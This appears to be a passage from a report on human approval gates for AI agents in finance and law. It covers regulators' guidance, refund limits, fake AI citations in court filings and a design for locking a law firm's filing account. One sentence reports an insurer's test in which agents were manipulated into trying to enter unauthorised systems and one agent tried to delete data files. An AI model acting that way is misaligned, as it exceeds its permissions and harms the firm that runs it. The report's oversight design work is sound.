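| Human-in-command | Managers decide how much autonomy an agent has | The agent works within its existing limits |
| Kill switch | Staff disable algorithmic trading | Trading continues |
| Contestability | A customer appeals against a loan refusal | The refusal stands |

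Only the first of the six is an approval gate. A bank that reports "human oversight" of an agent could mean any of them, so a customer or supervisor should ask which one it means.

For agents that move money, especially customers' money, the draft is more concrete. It suggests requiring one or two people to approve transactions above a certain value. It also suggests restricting agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the payment, and keeping an audit trail of each agent's transactions. Other suggestions include listing the actions an agent may never take and those that need approval, and giving each agent its own identifier.

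The draft also asks firms to check whether reviewers are really reviewing. A firm should investigate if reviewers always approve an agent's recommendations unchanged, or if they override the agent so often that it seems badly suited to its task. To find out whether a high approval rate means rubber-stamping, the firm can plant errors and see whether reviewers catch them.

The final report is firmer on agents. The FSB called for more intensive oversight in higher-risk uses and for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). A bank could write such a trigger as "any payment over $5,000, or any payment to a new account". The phrase "must seek" doesn't specify who applies the trigger. The payment gate should apply it, because otherwise the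 stop depends on the agent following its instructions.

The FSB also removed the draft's suggestion that firms adapt their staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final version warns instead that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The change is sensible because a bank controls its staff partly through pay, dismissal and the threat of prosecution, none of which has a reliable equivalent for an agent. According to DIGIT, one of the report's case studies describes a large life insurer that found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems they weren't authorised to use, and that one agent tried to delete data files.

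The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks and securities firms, welcomed the FSB's draft in July but asked for risk-based principles rather than prescriptive rules (GFMA, 2026). It largely got them, since the practices remain voluntary. Flexibility helps because a value limit suited to a global bank would be useless to a small broker. But "risk-based" has no fixed meaning, so a bank that sets its trigger at $1 million can describe its controls in the same words as one that sets it at $1,000.

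### How much a person can approve

In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, questioned whether human approval could be the main safeguard. She said that existing rules weren't written with autonomous agents in mind, and that keeping a person in the loop for everything an agent does was "unlikely to be realistic". She suggested that better frameworks for governance and accountability may be needed.

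The FSB doesn't ask for a person in every loop either, and a trigger for approval implies that most actions won't set it off. The conflict is only over payments. The June draft suggests that a person carry out each payment an agent prepares, which would put a person in the loop every time. A bank could technically follow that suggestion by having a clerk release the day's 2,000 payments with one click. That would be worse than at Cigna, where doctors signed denials in batches of 50.

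Breeden also said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. If many firms' agents respond in similar ways to the same event, they could all sell at once and deepen a fall in prices. She asked whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. The Bank is experimenting with simulations, with the Bank for International Settlements' innovation hub and Germany's central bank, to see which features of an agent's design might cause such herding. In September 2026 the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for a kill switch.

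American stock exchanges already have a market-wide stop. For most of the trading day, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close triggers a 15-minute halt in all share trading. The stop is enforced because every trade has to pass through a trading venue, which can refuse it. A halt for AI alone would be harder to enforce. A European firm must know which of its algorithms sent each order, but the exchange would also have to know which of those algorithms use AI. Stopping them might also remove many of the buyers needed in a falling market. Some members of the Bank's AI consortium raised a similar worry about critical functions.

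The FCA puts more weight on accountability. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out what it expects of firms that develop or use agents. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance even if someone else supplied the AI. They must show that they understand how much autonomy a system has and which controls it needs, both in real time and under stress.

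Accountability of this kind gives managers a reason to build good controls, but it doesn't stop a payment. It also depends on the firm being able to pay for its mistakes. A large bank can compensate customers for a day of errors. Knight was solvent on the morning of its failure but needed a rescue within the week, so holding it responsible afterwards did very little to protect its shareholders.

### When the customer's own agent pays

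A bank also receives payments from agents it doesn't control. Breeden gives the example of a person who tells an agent to "refill my fridge". She says the open questions include how people consent to many transactions at once and who is liable when one is wrong or fraudulent.

European payment law already has a gate for this. Under technical standards from 2018, when a customer pays online, the bank usually has to authenticate them with a code tied to one amount and one payee. The customer has to see both, and changing either invalidates the code. The code gives the same protection as the fingerprint the insurer's gate compares before it sends the hospital's $48,000.

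The standards let a bank skip the check for an online payment of up to €30, but it has to check again once the unchecked payments since the last authentication pass €100 in total, or once there have been five in a row. The customer therefore approves each large payment but only an occasional small one. An agent that spends €20 at a time would need its owner's approval again after about five purchases, which limits the damage but is inconvenient for tasks like grocery shopping.

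The gate also fails if the agent can complete the authentication itself. An agent with access to a customer's text messages may be able to read and enter the code, and the bank would then record an approval that the customer never gave. The FCA wants firms to work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. According to Albu, it also asks them to consider whether to accept payments from agents at all, and what liabilities they would take on.

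### Two thousand refunds a day

Suppose a bank's AI agent refunds customers for small disputed card charges. It makes 2,000 refunds a day, averaging $40 each, or $80,000 in total. The bank could have a person approve each refund, set hard limits, or check the refunds afterwards and hold a manager responsible.

Approving each refund takes a clerk a minute, so approving 2,000 a day takes 33 hours and needs six clerks. At $40 an hour, that costs about $1,330 a day. If 0.5% of refunds are wrong, the mistakes cost $400 a day. Even if the clerks caught every mistake, they would save less than a third of what they cost.

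For the second option, the bank sets three limits: $100 per refund, $200 per customer in any 30 days, and $100,000 a day in total. If somebody gains control of the agent and of *k* customers' accounts, and tries *n* refunds in one day, the most they can take that day is

min($100 × *n*, $200 × *k*, $100,000).

As with the insurer's supplier payments, each limit blocks some payments that the others would allow. A fraudster who used thousands of accounts to take one $100 refund a second would reach the daily limit in less than 17 minutes.

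The table compares the three options on three bad days. It assumes that clerks who approve refunds at this speed catch 60% of the bad ones, and it shows the bank's losses before any recoveries.

| What goes wrong | A person approves each refund | Limits only | Review the next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ordinary mistakes of $40 | $160 | $400 | $400 |
| A fraudster with ten accounts obtains 500 refunds of $100 | $20,000 | $2,000 | $50,000 |
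| A bug adds $8 to every refund | $6,400 | About $16,000 | $16,000 |

The $20,000 figure is probably too high, because a clerk would eventually notice that the same ten names keep recurring. But that may take a while if the clerk sees one refund at a time. The limit per customer blocks the third refund to each account.

The limits would let the bug run for months, because it raises the day's total to only $96,000, which is still under the cap, and nearly every refund stays below $100. Review the next morning is the cheapest way to find it, because any refund the clerk checks will show the error. If the bug affected only 5% of refunds, a clerk who checked 30 at random each day would have about a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of finding at least one affected refund that day.

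The bank should therefore combine the three. The gate pays refunds within the limits and holds any others for a clerk. If 30 requests a day exceed a limit and the clerk also checks 30 of the previous day's refunds, the work takes six hours at six minutes per case. One clerk can do this for $240 a day and have time to read each file. A named manager is responsible for the limits and for acting on what the clerk finds.

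This calculation suits refunds because the bank is risking its own money. If the agent paid customers' bills from their accounts, the customer would bear the first loss, and a missed rent payment may cost the customer much more than the rent itself. The FSB's draft is right to single out customers' funds. For those funds, the bank should base the limits on how much a customer could manage without for a few weeks, and ask the customer to approve any new payee.

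The gate has to keep the running totals, since an agent that reports its own spending can report it wrongly. The daily limit also has to cover all the bank's agents together. Ten agents with separate daily limits of $100,000 could lose $1 million in a day, and an eleventh would add another $100,000 to the possible loss without anyone deciding to accept the risk.

On a busy day, legitimate refunds may reach the cap by mid-afternoon, and staff will want to raise it. The bank can borrow the procedure from RTS 6, with the risk team verifying the request and a second person authorising it, and have the higher limit expire at midnight. If staff need the higher limit every Monday, the manager should openly raise the permanent limit for Mondays instead of relying on repeated exceptions.

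## Setting up gates in legal work

A law firm's approval gate has no total to check, unlike a bank's, which can add up the money at risk before any of it leaves. Someone has to read the cases a brief cites and decide whether they support its argument. Lawyers promise to do this when they sign the brief, but a court's filing system accepts it even if they haven't.

### What a signature certifies

Under Rule 11, an American federal court must strike a lawyer's unsigned motion unless the lawyer promptly corrects the omission (Counsel Stack, *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*). By signing, the lawyer certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe the filing has no improper purpose and the law supports its arguments, according to the summary in Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*.

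A court can see at once whether a filing is signed, but not whether the lawyer made the required inquiry before signing. A filing counts as signed if it is made through a lawyer's electronic account, the lawyer has authorised it, and the lawyer's name appears at the end. A paralegal with the password can therefore file a brief that the lawyer has approved but not read. Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, writes that lawyers often sign without considering what their signature means.

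The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies existing ethics rules to generative AI. It is advisory because each state sets its own rules for lawyers. The opinion warns that relying on AI output without appropriate verification "could violate the duty to provide competent representation", as quoted by Vaquill, a legal software vendor. It also covers other duties, including supervision and candour towards courts, according to UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512*.

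The opinion allows lawyers to check less when their experience with a specialised legal tool gives them good reason to trust it. This is risky because months of correct answers also encourage automation bias.

In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the English High Court dealt with two lawyers who had cited fictitious cases in separate proceedings. One, a solicitor, had relied on his client's research. The court held that a lawyer who relies on somebody else's AI research has the same duty to check it as one who relies on a trainee's work. It also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take "practical and effective measures" against misuse of AI. Neither lawyer faced contempt proceedings, but New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that in future cases the court will ask whether those leaders met their responsibilities.

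Some judges also require litigants to certify their use of AI. In November 2025, a magistrate in Delaware's Court of Chancery ordered a plaintiff without a lawyer to certify any future use of generative AI, according to a list of such orders kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

Disclosure works only if people know they have used AI and admit it. In November 2026, a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) described an English crown prosecutor who cited a non-existent case to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer to an internet search, and a lawyer might not think of such a search as using AI.

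A month later, in *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska Supreme Court considered a brief with two fictitious citations. The lawyer couldn't explain them and said that nobody had used generative AI to write that part. The court struck the citations and the arguments that rested on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel. As Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out, the court never established where the citations came from. It held that lawyers must verify citations either way. Checking the citations would have caught the problem, regardless of who or what invented them.

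### From *Mata v. Avianca* to 2,334 cases

The first well-known failure was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. One of the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research, and another signed the brief without checking it. The brief cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the airline and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge named as the author of a fake opinion.

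Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting such cases in 2025. His total was 2,334 on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most involve people representing themselves and more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. In Britain, a separate tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

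Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It leaves out mere allegations, except for some decisions that Charlotin chose to include even though nobody had confirmed the use of AI. It can't include fake citations that nobody noticed, or those that a judge noticed but ignored.

Charlotin's quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth quarter. He largely credits better AI models and tools, and thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. But the count may also be falling because the remaining errors are harder to spot, such as a real case cited for a point it doesn't support. An opponent can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to find that the brief misdescribes it.

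Courts have also gone beyond fines. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal court in Alabama disqualified a lawyer who had submitted unverified AI-generated citations, calling the conduct "recklessness in the extreme". *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a finding by the US Justice Department's misconduct office that a department lawyer had knowingly broken his duty of candour. He had told a court that fabricated quotations came from a draft filed by mistake, without disclosing that they came from an AI platform. The finding led to a referral for possible discipline.

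### Two firms with written policies

In April 2026, the New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a bankruptcy case, and opposing lawyers found invented material in it. The firm's letter of apology, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (2026), describes unusually thorough rules. Lawyers had to complete two training modules before using AI tools, and the firm tracked whether they had. The training told them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and the office manual required them to check every citation independently.

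Nobody followed the AI policy on this motion. The firm's separate citation review, which applied whether or not anyone had used AI, missed the errors. The letter acknowledged the firm's duty of accuracy under the bankruptcy court's Local Rule 9011-1(d). None of these rules could stop the motion, because the firm could file it even if nobody had done the checks.

The Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger had a similar policy. Richard Rollo, a partner, chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a pilot of an AI search tool. He used the tool to help draft and condense arguments in *Leiske v. Kidd*. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed a brief containing invented quotations without verifying the authorities himself.

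His correction made things worse. Vice Chancellor Lori Will found that he had deleted the quotation marks but kept the false statements of law. In her order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), she wrote that a lawyer can't meet the duty to verify by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program".

In November 2026, she ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 himself. Delaware's version of Rule 11 normally makes a firm share responsibility, but she did not hold his firm responsible. Brinsa reports that she found exceptional circumstances because the firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and more than 200 employees had completed AI ethics training.

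It seems fair not to punish a firm that had made a serious effort. But the ruling also lets other firms expect credit for a policy like the one that didn't stop the brief, so they have less reason to pay for a lock that would. The *Ayinde* judgment gives them more reason to pay for one, because a court that asks whether measures were effective may want to know what they prevented.

### Orders issued before anyone reviewed them

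Judges' offices have made the same mistake. In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors after their staff had used AI. Both explained what had happened in letters that October, after Senator Charles Grassley questioned them.

In New Jersey, an intern for Judge Julien Neals used ChatGPT for legal research, against the judge's policy. The court published the resulting opinion on 30 June, and defence lawyers identified apparent mistakes in it three weeks later. In Mississippi, a law clerk for Judge Henry Wingate used Perplexity to help draft a temporary restraining order, which can bind people as soon as a court issues it. The court issued the order on 20 July and replaced it three days later.

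Both judges already required several levels of review, including checks with citation software. Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025) each wrote that someone had issued an early draft before that review. The reviewers therefore had no chance to catch the errors, so we can't judge from these cases how well they check drafts. The court's system published whatever an authorised person uploaded.

Neals put his verbal policy in writing and strengthened his review process. Wingate now has a second law clerk independently review every draft, and printouts of all cited cases are attached to the final version. The printouts are the more useful change, because a fake case would be noticeably missing and the judge can immediately read any passage that seems doubtful. Neither letter describes a technical block on publishing an unreviewed draft.

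### Garfield.Law

In 2025 an English regulator, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), authorised a law firm on the condition that its AI system takes a step only when the client has approved it. The firm, Garfield.Law, uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. The system may not propose case law. Named solicitors remain responsible for everything it produces, and the firm had to supervise claims more closely during its launch.

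The two conditions work well together because a business owner can check whether a letter names the right customer and the right unpaid invoice, but probably can't tell whether a precedent is real or relevant. The ban on case law removes the output that this reviewer is least able to judge. The ban is a minor limitation in small debt claims, which often depend on an invoice and a contract, but it would make the design unsuitable for most appeals.

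The Law Gazette reports that Garfield's approval took eight months. The law firm Slaughter and May has since described Garfield's first reported court victory, which Garfield's founder believes is the first by any AI-powered law firm. The win shows that the service can take a claim through to judgment, but not how many claims contained mistakes or how often clients caught them.

### A lock on the filing account

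A law firm can go further than a written policy by keeping its court filing login inside an approval gate. Suppose the firm's AI agent has drafted a motion with 40 citations.

1. The gate stores the final document and its fingerprint. Any later edit sends the document back for checking.
2. A program without a language model extracts the citations and compares them with a list the drafter has supplied. If the two differ, the gate stops the filing until someone explains why.
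3. The program looks up each citation in a database of court decisions and compares the name, court and year. An invented case can carry the volume and page number of a real one.
4. The program searches each decision for the words the motion quotes from it.
5. A lawyer opens each decision, marks the passage that supports the motion's claim, and confirms or rejects the citation.
6. Once every citation has resolved and the lawyer has confirmed them all, the gate files that exact document, once.

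The lookup takes little work to build. Free Law Project, an American non-profit, offers a service that checks all of a brief's citations against more than 18 million in its database and flags any it can't find. Hicks, who writes for the organisation, stresses that the service confirms only that a case exists, not that it supports the point it is cited for.

A missing result doesn't prove that a case is fake, because the decision may be new, unpublished or foreign. The gate needs another way to check such citations, such as having a librarian fetch the decision from the court's own records. The drafter shouldn't supply the copy, because the lawyers in *Mata* supplied copies of fake decisions.

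As with the insurer's bank key, only the gate should hold the filing credential. Otherwise, a partner whose laptop still has the court password saved can bypass the gate and file at 11:50 pm.

Deadlines make it harder to fail closed. If the lookup service fails an hour before a filing is due, a strict lock could make the client lose the case. The lawyer can delete an unresolved citation and file without it. If the argument depends on that citation, a second lawyer could read the decision in the court's records and authorise an exception, which the gate logs. The firm should keep exceptions rare and review each one the next day, because urgent filings, like Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion, leave the least time for checking.

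### What the software can check

Hicks lists several kinds of mistake and what can catch each one. The table adds invented quotations to that list, along with what the gate could enforce in each case.

| Mistake | What can catch it | What the gate can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | A lookup | No filing until the case is found |
| The case is real but the quotation is invented | A search of the decision's text | No filing until the words match |
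| The case is real but doesn't support the claim | A careful reading | Only that a lawyer opened the case and marked a passage |
| A later court has overturned the case | A citator, a service that tracks how courts treat earlier decisions | No filing until a lawyer has answered the warning |
| The argument gives away a point the client needed | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | Only that such a lawyer approved the document |

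*Leiske v. Kidd* has an example of the third kind. The corrected brief cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that people who manage a company for others almost always have a personal financial stake aligned with it. The case is real, so a lookup would have found it, but it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit. Will found that the cited idea appears nowhere in the case.

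Rollo's correction would also have got past a carelessly designed gate. The text search would have blocked the invented quotations, but deleting the quotation marks would have left it nothing to check. When a quotation fails the search, the gate should therefore reopen that citation and require the lawyer to mark a supporting passage, even if the draft no longer quotes the source.

A language model might well detect that *Perconti* is about something else, and a firm should use one to flag doubtful citations for the lawyer. But the model's assessment is a judgement that may be wrong, whereas a simple program can look up whether a case exists, so the firm shouldn't let the model's approval open the lock.

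The lawyer's reading matters because a small error rate per citation adds up to a large risk across the motion. Suppose each of the 40 citations has a 2% chance of misdescribing its case, independently of the others. The motion then has a 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%, chance of containing at least one such error. If the lawyer catches 80% of the errors, the chance that at least one reaches the judge falls to 1 − 0.996⁴⁰, or about 15%. At five minutes per citation, the reading takes three hours and 20 minutes. Cutting the motion to its 15 most useful citations would reduce the reading to 75 minutes and the risk to about 6%.

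A lawyer can still mark a passage at random and press "confirm". But the gate records which passage the lawyer marked, and a supervisor can judge in a minute whether it relates to the claim. This makes careless approval easier to detect than it would be with only a signature.

### Advice by email and briefs from other firms

Much legal work never passes through a court's filing system. A lawyer might email a client that they have six years to sue when they have only three. No judge or opponent reads that email, so the client may discover the mistake only after the deadline. The mistake won't appear in Charlotin's database unless a court later rules on it.

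Sullivan & Cromwell's manual forbids sending anything to a client or regulator without professional judgement and oversight, but this rule, too, depends on lawyers following it. A firm can enforce a small part of it by running the citation lookup on outgoing mail and holding messages that cite a case the program can't find. The lookup wouldn't catch the wrong deadline, because that email cites nothing. If a client will stake a lot of money on the advice, the firm could require a formal letter that its document system releases only after a second lawyer approves it.

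Work from other firms can also bypass the gate. American courts often require an out-of-state firm to work with a local lawyer, who may be the one who files. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had violated professional conduct rules over a brief containing authorities invented by AI, and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

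A gate at the firm that wrote the brief would not have controlled that filing if the local lawyer used his own account. The gate therefore has to be on the account used to file, and the account holder needs enough time to check the brief before approving it. Checking a brief with 40 citations takes more than three hours, so local counsel's agreement with the drafting firm should require the final text at least a day before the deadline, with the supporting passage marked for every case.
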